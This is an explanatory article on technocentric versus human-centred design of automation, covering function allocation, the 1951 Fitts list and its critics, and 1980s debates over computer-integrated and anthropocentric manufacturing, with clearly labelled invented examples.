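# Human-centred and technocentric design of automation

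## What technocentric and human-centred automation mean

Technocentric design of automation, sometimes called technology-first or technology-centred design, starts from what machines can do and leaves people the remaining tasks. Human-centred design starts from people's tasks, abilities and responsibilities and fits the automation to them. People working with the same equipment can have very different jobs, depending on which approach its designers took.

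Automation means a machine or program carrying out a function that a person did or could do. Thermostats and autopilots are both examples. Definitions vary in scope. *Automation*, a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, restricts the word to functions that people formerly carried out. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, use an encyclopedia definition that also includes tasks no unaided person could do. The operator is the person who works with the automation, supervises it or takes over from it, such as a pilot, a machinist or a driver.

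### The basic terms

Two design decisions recur throughout the dispute. One is function allocation, or which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. The other is transparency, or how far the operator can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The FAA asks that, at a minimum, an automated system keep its user informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output". A mode is a setting that determines what an input does. For example, typing 80 into a control panel might set a temperature in one mode and a valve opening in another. In *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, Inagaki (2006) goes further, requiring that the operator be able to understand the reasons behind the automation's conclusions, recognise what it is about to do, work from the same picture of the situation as the automation,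 and know its limits.

Once a machine does the minute-to-minute work, the operator's job usually becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automatic system, watching it and stepping in when needed. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides this job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) compares the operator to a supervisor who gives a human subordinate goals and limits and leaves the subordinate to carry out the work.

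To do any of this, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver who sees brake lights, realises that the traffic is stopping and expects the lorry behind to stop late does all three. Situation awareness is a property of the person, while transparency is a property of the machine and its display, and more of one does not guarantee more of the other. The FAA warns that a screen showing too much at once becomes cluttered and hard to search.

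### Two design procedures

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two traditional ways of allocating functions that together make up the technocentric procedure. In leftover allocation, designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to operators. Economic allocation also leaves a function to a person if automating it would cost more than hiring someone to do it. Designers following the combined procedure list the functions the system must perform, allocate them by these two rules, and then develop procedures and training for the functions left to operators.

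Inagaki objects that neither rule takes account of what people are like. Operators may not be able to tell whether they or the automation are responsible for a given function, and the procedure does not ensure that the tasks left to them form a satisfying job.

"Technocentric" is mostly a critics' label that took hold in the arguments over factories in the 1980s. The FAA defines technology-centred automation as automation "implemented simply because the technology is available", which few engineers would accept as a description of their own work. *Design for Human-Automation and Human-Autonomous Systems*, a chapter in the *Springer Handbook of Automation*, also uses the term for something designers must avoid. The people critics call technocentric have ordinary and respectable aims. They want lower costs, precision, and safety through the removal of human error. Sheridan includes the first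 two in his definition of automation, as the things machines do for people faster, more accurately and with less time, material and labour.

The safety argument assumes that operators are a source of error. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, describe design strategies that treat people as potential nuisances, prone to error and best kept out of the immediate work. EUROCONTROL's white paper on air traffic management, *Human Factors Integration in ATM System Design*, describes a similar tendency in accident reports to assume that the system is basically safe and the human operator is its weak part. This view has some basis, since people get tired and make mistakes, while an automatic controller can hold a temperature steady all night. Critics object mainly to the order in which designers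 ask their questions.

Human-centred design reverses that order. The FAA tells designers to choose a system's human-centred goals before defining its functions. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, draft a successor to that guidance in which the operator's role follows from their responsibilities and capabilities rather than being a by-product of how the automation was implemented. Much of the wording goes back to Charles Billings, who wrote the doctrine of human-centred automation for aviation.

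In human-centred design, the designer first asks what the system is for and who will answer for it, and then what that person must know and be able to do. Martin and colleagues argue that people can carry responsibility only if they have the knowledge and skill to master the situation and the authority and latitude to act on them. An operator may lack the knowledge to tell when to press the stop button, or may see trouble coming but need a manager's permission to press it. The designer works out the displays, the controls and the operator's regular tasks from these needs, and only then chooses what to automate. The FAA allows automation if it improves performance without reducing the operator's involvement or situation awareness. It also requires tests with representative users, both when the automation works and when it fails.

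Both procedures can end with a machine doing the same task. The difference often shows in what surrounds that task.

### An invented chemical plant

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A pump feeds a chemical into a tank, where it reacts and gives off heat. The product comes out correctly at 80 °C. Above 95 °C the mixture begins to decompose, which releases more heat, and cooling can no longer control the temperature. A controller reads a temperature sensor and adjusts a cooling-water valve to keep the reading at 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, and one operator is on shift.

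A technocentric team lists the functions and automates measuring the temperature, moving the valve and sounding the alarm, because it finds cheap equipment for all three. It runs the controller and the alarm from a single sensor to save the cost of a second. The operator still chooses the target temperature, because recipes change every week and a program to do it would cost more than the operator. Checking that the readings are believable is hard to specify, and the team doesn't assign it to anyone in particular. The display has the temperature, a green lamp for automatic control and a red one for the alarm, and training takes a morning.

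The human-centred team starts from the purpose, which is to produce good batches and prevent a runaway reaction, and from the fact that the operator is responsible for both. The operator must therefore be able to know the true temperature, see whether the controller is keeping that temperature in range, and stop the feed in time. The team automates the valve too, since a person would do that job worse. But it gives the alarm its own sensor, adds a program that flags any gap of three degrees between the two sensors, and has the operator run one batch a week by hand. The display shows both temperature readings, the valve opening and the feed rate, each with a trace of the past hour.

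| Task | Technocentric plant | Human-centred plant |
|---|---|---|
| Set the target temperature | Operator | Operator |
| Adjust the cooling valve | Controller | Controller; operator for one batch a week |
| Sound the alarm at 90 °C | Alarm, on the controller's sensor | Alarm, on its own sensor |
| Check that readings are believable | Operator, by default | Operator, with a program comparing two sensors |
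| Stop the feed | Operator, after the alarm | Operator, on the alarm or on earlier signs |

One night the controller's sensor begins to drift, reading a further degree below the true temperature every four minutes. The controller works as designed and keeps the reading at 80 °C by gradually closing the cooling valve, so the liquid warms up while the reading stays the same. After an hour the liquid is at 95 °C.

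In the technocentric plant, the operator has checked the display a dozen times and seen a reading of 80 °C and a green lamp each time. Then decomposition begins and the reading finally rises. The controller opens the valve fully, but too late. When the reading reaches 90 °C and the alarm sounds, the liquid is at 105 °C or more. The operator now has a red lamp, a reading that is at least 15 degrees too low, and no record of what led up to the alarm.

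In the human-centred plant, the warning about the two sensors comes after twelve minutes, with the liquid at 83 °C. The operator cannot yet know which sensor is at fault, but the trace shows the cooling valve closing while the feed stays constant, which suggests that the controller is using a reading that is too low. The operator has 48 minutes left to take over the valve or stop the feed. If the operator misses the warning, the alarm on the separate sensor still sounds at a true 90 °C, twenty minutes before decomposition.

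The comparison is not quite fair, because only one team bought a second sensor. A technocentric engineer would reply that the solution is more automation, with three sensors, a program that discards any reading that disagrees with the other two, and a feed valve that shuts by itself. That is a good solution for this fault, and would probably be more dependable than an operator at four in the morning. A weakness of the human-centred plant is that its warning will sometimes be false, and the FAA notes that people who get frequent false alarms come to ignore them or switch them off.

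The two teams' main disagreement is about faults that nobody has listed. Martin and colleagues divide situations in large systems into the familiar and frequent, the familiar and infrequent, and the unfamiliar and infrequent. Designers can prepare for a situation they know about, even a rare one, by weighing its likelihood against its cost. When an unfamiliar situation occurs, the operator has no prepared response. We cannot use an invented plant to establish how often that happens, or whether someone who mostly watches can cope when it does.

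In real plants, poor transparency can undermine the technocentric aims too. Martin and colleagues describe computers that optimise process plants by recommending corrections to every setting at once. Operators think about one danger at a time, and one of them might have a rule never to take a certain temperature above 435 degrees, because coke would form in the equipment. The computer recommends 439, along with 0.7% more flow in one place and 0.8 bar less pressure in another. The changes may well cancel out, but the operator can't check this, and management still blames the operator for any upset. So the operator ignores the computer to be safe, and the plant doesn't get the savings that justified buying it.

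### Three aims under one name

Sheridan (1995), in *Human centered automation*, called the term fashionable and said its precise meaning was not commonly understood. By 2002 he had distinguished ten meanings, and Inagaki reports that Sheridan found contradictions among them. Separating three aims clears up much of the confusion.

Some people use "human-centred" to mean that automation should improve the performance of the person and the machine together. The standard definition of ergonomics, which EUROCONTROL quotes, includes this aim as "overall system performance". It can be measured in accidents, output or cost. The aim does not guarantee the operator a role, because it would favour a plant with no staff if that plant had fewer accidents and made better batches.

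Others use "human-centred" to mean that people keep authority and responsibility. The FAA forbids taking the user out of the command role because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. Only the second reason would weaken as machines became more reliable, and Martin and colleagues say that whether people should be in charge is not a technical question. Inagaki treats the question as more open. He cites a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end car collisions in which 37.9% of the drivers neither braked nor steered. An emergency brake that acts without the driver's order breaks the rule that the human must be in command, but he thinks figures like these are a reason to allow it.

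The remaining aim is skilled and satisfying work. Sheridan lists what alienates people from automated work, including loss of skills, loss of control over the job, a workload that swings between extremes and a feeling of being unproductive. Martin and colleagues connect this to safety, arguing that people reduced to minding machines lose the willingness and the ability to act responsibly. Their argument is about performance, but someone who cares about good work for its own sake would value it even if the argument were wrong.

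Suppose the owners of the invented plant consider an automatic cut-off that stops the feed at 92 °C whatever the operator does. On performance grounds, they should install it if the accidents it prevents cost more than the batches it spoils. Someone concerned with authority would ask whether the operator can override it and who answers for a spoiled batch. The cut-off hardly affects the quality of the operator's job, which depends much more on running the weekly batch by hand. That practice might be worth keeping even if those batches came out slightly worse.

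Experts have divided along much the same line. In 1984 Sheridan surveyed twenty members of two groups within the international federation of control engineers, one concerned with human-machine systems and the other with the social effects of automation. According to Martin and colleagues, the human-machine group saw variation in how people work as a nuisance, while the social-effects group saw it as an asset. The sample was small, and Martin and colleagues thought the gap was already narrowing. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2025), in *The ironies of human factors*, still find the nuisance view prevalent in human factors, the discipline that studies how to fit machines to people. They argue that the field's usual remedies, including automation, would seldom work if operators did not vary what they do.

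## The 1951 Fitts list: giving each task to whoever does it better

Leftover allocation and economic allocation both begin with the machine. Under another rule, designers compare the person and the machine on each task and give it to whichever does it better. The rule goes back to the report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with Alphonse Chapanis, Walter Grether and seven other psychologists.

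The Air Navigation Development Board was planning new equipment for American air traffic control and wanted a long-term programme of research on the people who would use it, so it paid for the report. The ten psychologists studied the existing system during the summer of 1950 and wrote their first draft in ten days at the end of August. More than 25 outside experts then criticised it.

Nobody knew what the future system would look like, so Fitts and his co-authors set out four possibilities. Machines might do everything with no operators, do everything while people watched and stood ready to take over, or do most of the work and leave some critical functions to people. Alternatively, people might keep the main responsibility and get better displays, radios and computers. To help planners choose, the report compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements.

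| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly to signals, and exerting great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing masses of information for years and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
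| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors gave reasons for these entries. The eye can see a match flare fifteen miles away on a dark night. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and however dusty it is, which no instrument of the time could do. A machine would try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, while an experienced controller facing an unprecedented emergency could draw on similar past ones. To show that machines respond faster, they cited an experiment in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented in the air, then shown the instrument panel and asked to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start moving the controls, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner.

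### What the ten psychologists held back from claiming

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and many treated it as a rule for design. Fitts and his colleagues had been more careful, writing that people "appear to surpass present-day machines" and cautioning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They based some of their answers on experiments and said that others were little better than informed opinion. They called the comparison a starting point and left out costs, training and how to maintain skills, though they noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

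Some of the firmest conclusions that Fitts and his colleagues reached are not on the list. They believed that people make poor monitors, because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive. So they proposed that machines should monitor people, with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of air. They also wanted the operator's tasks to be active and interesting in themselves. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that commissioned the work, expected readers to dispute the claim about monitoring. His foreword also endorsed the principle that "machines should be made for men", which is close to what human-centred designers argued decades later.

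### One controller's task

In an invented example, a controller is bringing two aircraft in to a runway that needs two minutes between landings. One is 20 nautical miles away at 180 knots, and the other is 24 nautical miles away at 240 knots.

Detecting aircraft in 1951 meant picking faint echoes out of the clutter on a radar screen, which was a job for a person. Remembering had to be divided between person and machine. When the controller replaced an assigned height with a new one, a machine was better suited to storing it because it could erase the old figure completely. Knowing how traffic at the airport behaved when fog came in required long-term memory, so that task went to the person.

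The list gives computing to the machine and deciding to the person. The machine calculates that the slower aircraft will arrive in 6 minutes 40 seconds and the faster one in 6 minutes, so one of them must be held back. Holding back the slower aircraft would mean a delay of 80 seconds, and holding back the faster one would mean a delay of 160. The controller heard the slower aircraft's pilot mention ice on the wings a few minutes ago, so he or she brings that aircraft in first despite the longer delay.

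That job is demanding and probably interesting. If the machines improve, digital radar can find and label the aircraft, and a database can hold every instruction and the record of every foggy morning. The same rule then gives detecting and remembering to the machines and leaves the controller only the deciding. A screen recommends landing the faster aircraft first, and the controller approves or refuses.

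The reason for refusing came from a part of the job that the controller no longer does. The pilot mentioned the ice over the radio, and a controller who looks up only when prompted for a decision may never connect the remark with this aircraft. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody can decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. But their list treats detecting, remembering and judging as separate abilities, when a controller builds up the picture needed for judging by detecting and remembering.

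In practice, air traffic control has been only partly automated. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, noted that aircraft had carried autopilots and flight management systems for many years, while controllers' workstations had only tools that suggest or recommend. He described pressure to go further and let automation look for possible collisions, alerting the controller when one threatened. He doubted that the controller would then have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide what to do and radio the aircraft.

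### Jordan's objection

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan asked why the list had led to so little. Two experienced practitioners had just concluded that, after ten years of work, there was still no adequate systematic method for allocating functions. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that Jordan accepted the facts in every existing version of the list as correct. He thought the mistake was to compare people with machines at all.

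To compare people with machines, a designer needs a scale that fits both, such as speed, force or error rate. Engineers describe machines in these terms, so an exact description of a human function in the same terms is close to a specification for a machine that performs it. Engineers can then keep improving the machine after the person has reached their limit. On any such scale, the person therefore tends to come second eventually, and looks like a slow and unreliable machine. Jordan concluded that to the extent people are comparable to machines, machines can replace them, and the sensible policy is to "design the man out of the system".

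He proposed treating people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. On this view, asking which is better makes little sense, since the work needs both. For the invented controller, the useful question is how to combine the computer's arithmetic with the controller's knowledge of the ice in one decision. One answer is a display that shows which facts went into the recommended order, so the controller can see that the ice was not one of them.

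Fitts came to share some of these doubts. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also reasoned that if we understood how a person performs a function, we should be able to build a device that does it as well or better, so any lasting human advantage reflects our ignorance of psychology. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected "who does what" methods altogether.

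Complementarity has its own weakness, since it gives engineers no way to decide whether to automate a given function. To explain how people and machines differ, Jordan also compared them, contrasting flexible people with consistent machines. De Winter and Dodou count this contrast as a shortened Fitts list, and it depended on the machines of its day as much as the original list did.

### A defence sixty years later

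Despite the criticism, the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions, according to a 1997 review cited by De Winter and Dodou, perhaps partly because the list had no successor. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) saw little progress on function allocation in more than sixty years. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) still uses the list and the objections to it as reference points in discussing AI tools for designers.

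De Winter and Dodou think the list survives because it is a good theory. They treat it as an explanation of decisions engineers have already made rather than a guide for making them. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine does it better than they do and otherwise have no reason to.

They judge the list by six criteria that psychologists use for scientific models:

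- **Plausibility.** Speed, precision, power and cost do drive automation.
- **Explanatory adequacy.** The statements are consistent with each other and with what psychologists know about fatigue, boredom and memory.
- **Interpretability.** Anyone can understand them.
- **Simplicity.** There are eleven of them and no equations.
- **Descriptive adequacy.** In aircraft, robots and cars, machines mostly do the routine work, and people diagnose, plan and decide.
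- **Generalisability.** The list covers physical and mental work, and in their view most of it still held after sixty years.

They also reject Jordan's objection that the list reduces people to machine parts, because it includes improvisation, induction and judgement among human strengths, and nobody in 1951 could describe these in mechanical terms. They add that critics who rely on complementarity offer theories too vague to test. They also point out that the rest of the report already covered many of the problems for which later writers criticised automation, including loss of skill and the difficulty of taking over from a failed machine.

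This explains well why people keep citing the list, but it is a much weaker defence of using it. A critic of technocentric design could accept that designers automate whatever machines do better and still object to the practice. The pattern is also hard to test, because when a company automates a function, we can nearly always find some respect, if only cost, in which the machine was better. De Winter and Dodou support the claim about real systems mainly with the judgements of other experts, and they don't count the cases where the list predicted correctly and those where it failed.

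The reply to Jordan depends on what machines could do at the time. People could not be compared with machines at improvisation and induction because no machine could do either, and Fitts and his co-authors described both as abilities that machines could not yet duplicate. De Winter and Dodou conceded that by 2011 computers sometimes beat people at recognising faces and reading lips. They argued that people still saw the bigger picture, citing as partial evidence that artificial intelligence had failed to deliver what its promoters promised in the 1960s.

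### A survey and an experiment

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked people whether humans or machines were now superior on each of the eleven statements. In class, 249 engineering master's students answered using an electronic voting system, and another 2,948 respondents from 103 countries answered through a crowdsourcing website. Respondents judged machines superior in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had assigned to people.

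Respondents thus credited machines with half of the abilities that the list had assigned to humans. The survey measured opinion, and respondents may have been thinking of very different machines. De Winter and Hancock also found that the 1951 report had anticipated some of the disagreement, for example by noting that instruments can respond to wavelengths that eyes and ears miss.

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, measured performance instead. They had 26 people remove simulated damage from a surface with a tool on the end of a robot arm. The damage appeared as three black rectangles on a screen. Removing it took two steps, placing the tool over a rectangle and pressing down. Pressing where no damage was left created new damage. Each participant did five trials under each of four allocations, in a balanced order. The person did both steps, the person placed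 the tool and the robot pressed, the robot placed the tool and the person pressed, or the robot did both. When the robot did both, it made planned mistakes, and the participant had to stop it with a button.

Mol and colleagues expected the person to be better at positioning the tool and the robot to be better at applying force. Participants did less accidental damage when the tasks were divided this way than when the roles were reversed. They also found the work less tiring and less frustrating, and rated the system as more useful. Completion times were about the same.

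Mol and colleagues take this as support for the Fitts list. But neither mixed arrangement was faster or more accurate than a person working alone. The robot working alone was the fastest and did the least accidental damage. If performance decides, the robot should do both jobs and leave the person the button, as Jordan predicted. Part of the robot's advantage came from the experimenters, who had tuned it close to the limits of what a person could physically do. Still, the experiment does not show that people were better at positioning.

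The case for leaving positioning to people came from how participants felt about the work, which the Fitts list doesn't cover. Giving up positioning reduced their sense of autonomy much more than giving up pressing did, perhaps because whoever places the tool decides where the work goes next. Participants felt least useful and least engaged when the robot did both tasks, yet they accepted that arrangement about as readily as working by hand. They were mostly men, aged 22 to 42, in a short laboratory session, and their views might have changed after a year of watching the robot.

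### The human column in late 2026

Two of the six human advantages, detecting faint signals and long-term storage, have largely gone, and the change is clearest in detection. Sheridan called the list "well out of date" in 2014 because sensors and computers had overtaken people in many of the abilities Fitts had credited to humans. However, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment is harder than storing it, and a machine cannot recall a remark about ice that it never received.

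The comparison on pattern perception is more mixed than respondents thought in 2015. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share partly reflects the test, since 58% of the questions included an image, but models also struggled with perception in other tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyses 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks, and attributes 53% of them to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best model scored 45.3% at recognising text in images.

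People no longer do better at every perceptual task. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, scored 90.8% on the 136 questions from which Kelly and colleagues derived the rest. The models' weakness was consistency. When a model had to be right on all four tries at each of four versions of a question, the average for the best five fell to 85.8%. The human raters did not take this sixteen-attempt test. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had failed and most people had passed, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary visual work.

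The comparison between people and machines has changed most for improvisation and induction. Fitts and his co-authors thought a machine could try only the solutions its designer had planned for. Among recent advances, Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also cite a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Such work goes well beyond choosing among planned solutions. A finished proof is deductive, but finding one takes the kind of invention that the 1951 report reserved for people. Machine learning performs induction in the narrower sense of drawing general rules from masses of data.

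Success at proving theorems, though, is weak evidence of the flexibility that Fitts and his co-authors valued most, which was coping with sudden equipment failures and unforeseen problems. A model can fail at a proof a thousand times without harm because a proof checker will reject the failures, but a controller with two aircraft converging gets one attempt and finds out only afterwards whether it was right.

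Judgement is the hardest ability to assign to either humans or machines. Fitts and his colleagues described it as using experience of similar situations to handle a new one, and AI models can clearly do some of that. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou reported that statistical prediction rivalled human judgement. But in many cases that call for judgement, people disagree about the right answer, so there is no agreed score for comparing humans with machines. Even if a machine had better judgement, we would still have to decide who should answer for the decision.

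Jordan thought people were flexible but inconsistent, and machines were consistent but inflexible. An AI model that proves a theorem and then miscounts coffee mugs on the third try fits his description of people fairly well. Designers can no longer assume that a machine will at least be consistent.

### Designing for decades

An air traffic control system may stay in service for decades, and its designers build part of the division of labour into equipment that is expensive to change. If they follow today's list, they risk building in a comparison of people and machines that will soon be wrong. Forecasting how that comparison will change is not much safer. Fitts and his co-authors declined to try it, and the view of artificial intelligence that de Winter and Dodou relied on in 2011 lasted about fifteen years. Software makes it easier to reassign tasks later, but each change also affects what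 operators practise and what they know about the traffic.

The comparison between people and machines changes mainly because machines change. People in 2026 still react slowly when disoriented, attend to one difficult problem at a time and lose concentration when they have nothing to do. The report's recommendation that operators have active work and a current picture of the situation is therefore a better basis for a long-lived design than its famous list. These requirements don't determine who should do each task, and they don't apply if a system needs no operator. But they count against a design in which the machine detects, remembers and computes while the controller waits to approve the result, however good the machine becomes.

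## Factories in the 1980s: the unmanned plant against the skilled worker

In the early 1980s the dispute reached the machine shop, where machinists make metal parts on tools such as lathes, which spin a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Since the 1950s manufacturers had been able to run lathes by numerical control, in which a program controls the machine's movements instead of a machinist. Computer numerical control (CNC) gave each machine its own computer, and engineers began to ask how much else in the factory they could connect to these computers.

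Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) was the plan to connect every stage of production by computer, from design to shipping. A designer would draw a part on a screen. Planning software would choose the machines, the tools and the order of cuts, and send a program over the network to each machine. Robots and conveyors would carry the parts while a central computer scheduled orders and tracked stock. In the complete version, nobody would touch the part or retype any information about it between the drawing and the loading bay.

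Brödner and Oehlke (2008), in *Introduction*, trace this plan to the belief that engineers can model work completely and therefore remove it. Moniz (2010), in *Anthropocentric-based robotic and autonomous systems*, recalls companies announcing a future "unmanned factory" as the height of competitiveness, and calls the idea naive. Some engineers had more modest aims. Cutkosky, Fussell and Milligan (1983), in *Precision Flexible Machining Cells within a Manufacturing System*, designed a group of machines that would run unattended overnight for a small-batch manufacturer, and used commercially available equipment where they could.

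### The case for an empty factory

The obvious reason for building an unmanned plant was to save on wages. An unattended machine could also run overnight without a night shift, which mattered when the machine cost far more than a machinist's annual pay.

Repeatability was another part of the unmanned plant's appeal. Two good machinists may make the same part differently and at different speeds, so a manager can't predict when the batch will be ready or easily trace a fault. A program makes the same movements for every part. Central planning also appealed, because a planner who sees every order can put the urgent ones first, while a machinist sees only the work waiting at the lathe. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch* adds that when programmers and operators are different people, the programmer can prepare one job while the machine is cutting another.

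These arguments go back to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which took planning away from workers and gave it to specialists, who prescribed one best way to do each job. Attewell, Huey and colleagues (1995), in *Emerging Technologies in Work Design*, think Taylor's methods damaged motivation and quality, but accept that they were fairly successful for their intended purpose.

At least one manufacturer came close to an unmanned plant. *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?* (Robert Kaplan, 1986) describes an $18 million system installed by the Japanese toolmaker Yamazaki. Yamazaki cut the number of machines from 68 to 18, the number of employees from 215 to 12, and the average time to process a part from 35 days to 1.5 days.

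### Skill that nobody has written down

The best-known opponents of the unmanned plant were engineers. Mike Cooley had designed aircraft components and led a trade union, Howard Rosenbrock was a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, and Peter Brödner worked on manufacturing in Germany. European researchers called the alternative "anthropocentric", from the Greek for human being, and its opposite "technocentric". Kovacs and Moniz use "anthropocentric" and "human-centred" as synonyms in *Issues on the production anthropocentric systems*.

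Their argument starts from tacit skill, meaning what people can do but cannot fully put into words. Machinists used to feel through their hands how a cut was going. Attewell and colleagues report that when manufacturers enclosed the new machines in heavy metal hoods, some machinists learned to hear slight changes of tone in what outsiders took for noise, and stopped jobs that were about to go wrong. An analyst listing the machinist's tasks would probably have missed this skill.

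Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, argued that people's ability to handle uncertainty makes a system more robust. Designers, he said, see human judgement as a source of uncertainty and so conclude that a good system has as little of it as possible. He also rejected the compromise of giving creative work to people and routine work to machines. He said that designers form their judgements while working through the routine calculations, and that nobody can state in advance when the creative part should begin. This is a problem for both Jordan's idea of complementary people and machines and the Fitts list.

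Rosenbrock thought engineers could approach any skilled job in two ways. They could accept the skill and build better tools for it, or they could break the job into simple choices that someone with less training could make. He took the first approach in his own field with software for designing control systems. It did the heavy calculation and drew displays that let an engineer judge whether a system would be stable and see how to improve it.

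Brödner's alternative to CIM was a different kind of factory as well as a different kind of machine. He proposed "production islands", in which a group of skilled workers makes a whole family of parts and plans its own work. *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work* (Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett, 1988) cites him for the claim that such groups respond better to a changing market than a central hierarchy does.

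The three men were making a prediction as well as a complaint. People learn tacit skill by practising it, so a plant that stops using the skill will lose it within a working generation. The plant will then have nobody who can cope when customers order something new or a machine goes wrong. (The same loss matters for safety, which became a separate argument.)

A defender of CIM could answer that sensors can also pick up vibration and that programmers can learn from each fault. This argument is stronger for factories that make fewer kinds of parts. A company making one part for three years can spend months perfecting the program, which is impossible for a company that gets forty new drawings a month.

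### The lathe at UMIST

In 1981 Rosenbrock set out a research project called "A flexible manufacturing system in which operators are not subordinate to machines". A flexible manufacturing system is a group of CNC machines, linked by automatic transport, that can switch from making one part to making another. The engineers on the project wanted to counter Taylorism, and social scientists joined them. In *Designing Human-centred Technology* (1989), Rosenbrock presents the result as a tool that supports skill rather than a machine that replaces it.

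Usually, a programmer in a planning office read the drawing, named its points, lines and surfaces, and described the tool's path in a restricted set of commands. The operator in the workshop loaded the program and the metal, pressed start and watched. Cooley cites a trade magazine's report that a mental age of twelve was enough for the operator's job.

The UMIST team moved the programming to the lathe, where the machinist described the part. Software worked out suitable cutting conditions, which the machinist could accept or change.

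| Task | Planning-office arrangement | UMIST lathe |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cuts and their order | Programmer | Machinist |
| Calculate speeds | Programmer, with tables or software | Software, subject to the machinist's changes |
| Judge the first part | Operator or inspector, who reports back | Machinist |
| Correct the program | Programmer | Machinist |
| Cut the rest of the batch | Machine | Machine |

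An invented job shows the difference this makes. A customer wants forty steel shafts, each made by cutting a bar 50 mm in diameter along 300 mm of its length. The recommended cutting speed for this steel is 160 metres a minute. Dividing that by the bar's circumference gives a lathe speed of about 1,020 turns a minute. The tool advances 0.3 mm per turn, so one pass takes 59 seconds.

Because the bar is long and thin, it vibrates at that speed, which leaves ripples in the surface. The machinist at the UMIST lathe hears the vibration on the first shaft and lowers the cutting speed to 120 metres a minute. Each pass now takes 79 seconds and the batch takes about 13 minutes longer, but the shafts are good. The machinist also knows to start slower the next time a drawing shows a thin shaft.

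Under the planning-office arrangement, the operator might hear the same noise. Many CNC machines had a knob for slowing the cut, so the operator could often save the batch if management allowed it. But the program in the office stayed the same, and the programmer didn't learn of the problem unless someone reported it.

The planning office has an advantage too. If the machinist spends half an hour writing the program while the lathe stands idle, that adds 45 seconds to the production time of each of the forty shafts, nearly as much as the cut itself. The added time per shaft is greater in smaller batches, where the human-centred designers expected to do best. A control that lets the machinist write the next program while the current batch is running solves this problem.

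Rosenbrock also acknowledged that such a design is hard to test. According to Rauner and colleagues, he warned that a laboratory lacks a real pay system and real work pressure, and that people often perform differently simply because researchers take an interest in them.

A company could also give machinists better jobs without a special lathe. Burnes (1988), in *New technology and job design*, followed nine engineering companies for three years as they introduced CNC. He concluded that the technology did not determine the machinists' jobs, and that managers' values and competence and each company's existing habits mattered more. Some toolmakers also sold controls for shop-floor programming as ordinary products. In 1981 Yamazaki, the company with the nearly empty factory, brought out a control that a machinist could program by answering questions on its screen. In Germany, programming at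 the machine had become more common by the early 1990s.

### ESPRIT 1217 and the anthropocentric programme

The largest attempt to build a complete human-centred factory system was project 1217 of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. The Greater London Enterprise Board coordinated the project. Cooley, who worked for the board, puts the funding at £3.8 million over three years, for nine partners in three countries. Danish teams worked on design software, German teams on production planning and British teams on running the machines. The teams intended to treat workers' subjective judgements as valid knowledge.

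Rauner and colleagues describe how the project tried to make this usable for engineers. They graded jobs on six dimensions: control over time, freedom to move about, contact with other people, responsibility, learning and control over stress. A worker tied to one spot and to the machine's rhythm was at the bottom of the scale, and a group that planned and ran its own workshop was at the top. They admitted that human-centredness is "ultimately a subjective concept", and that the future users of a system often disagree about what they want.

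CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists three demonstrations. At Rolls-Royce's plant in Leavesden, the partners built a turning cell in which overhead gantries loaded the lathes and a computer controlled the group. At a small factory near Portsmouth, they applied human-centred principles to a cell making electrical connectors. In Bremen, they showed software that let workers schedule their own cell, and a program that let people sketch a part by hand, discuss it and send the result to the design computer.

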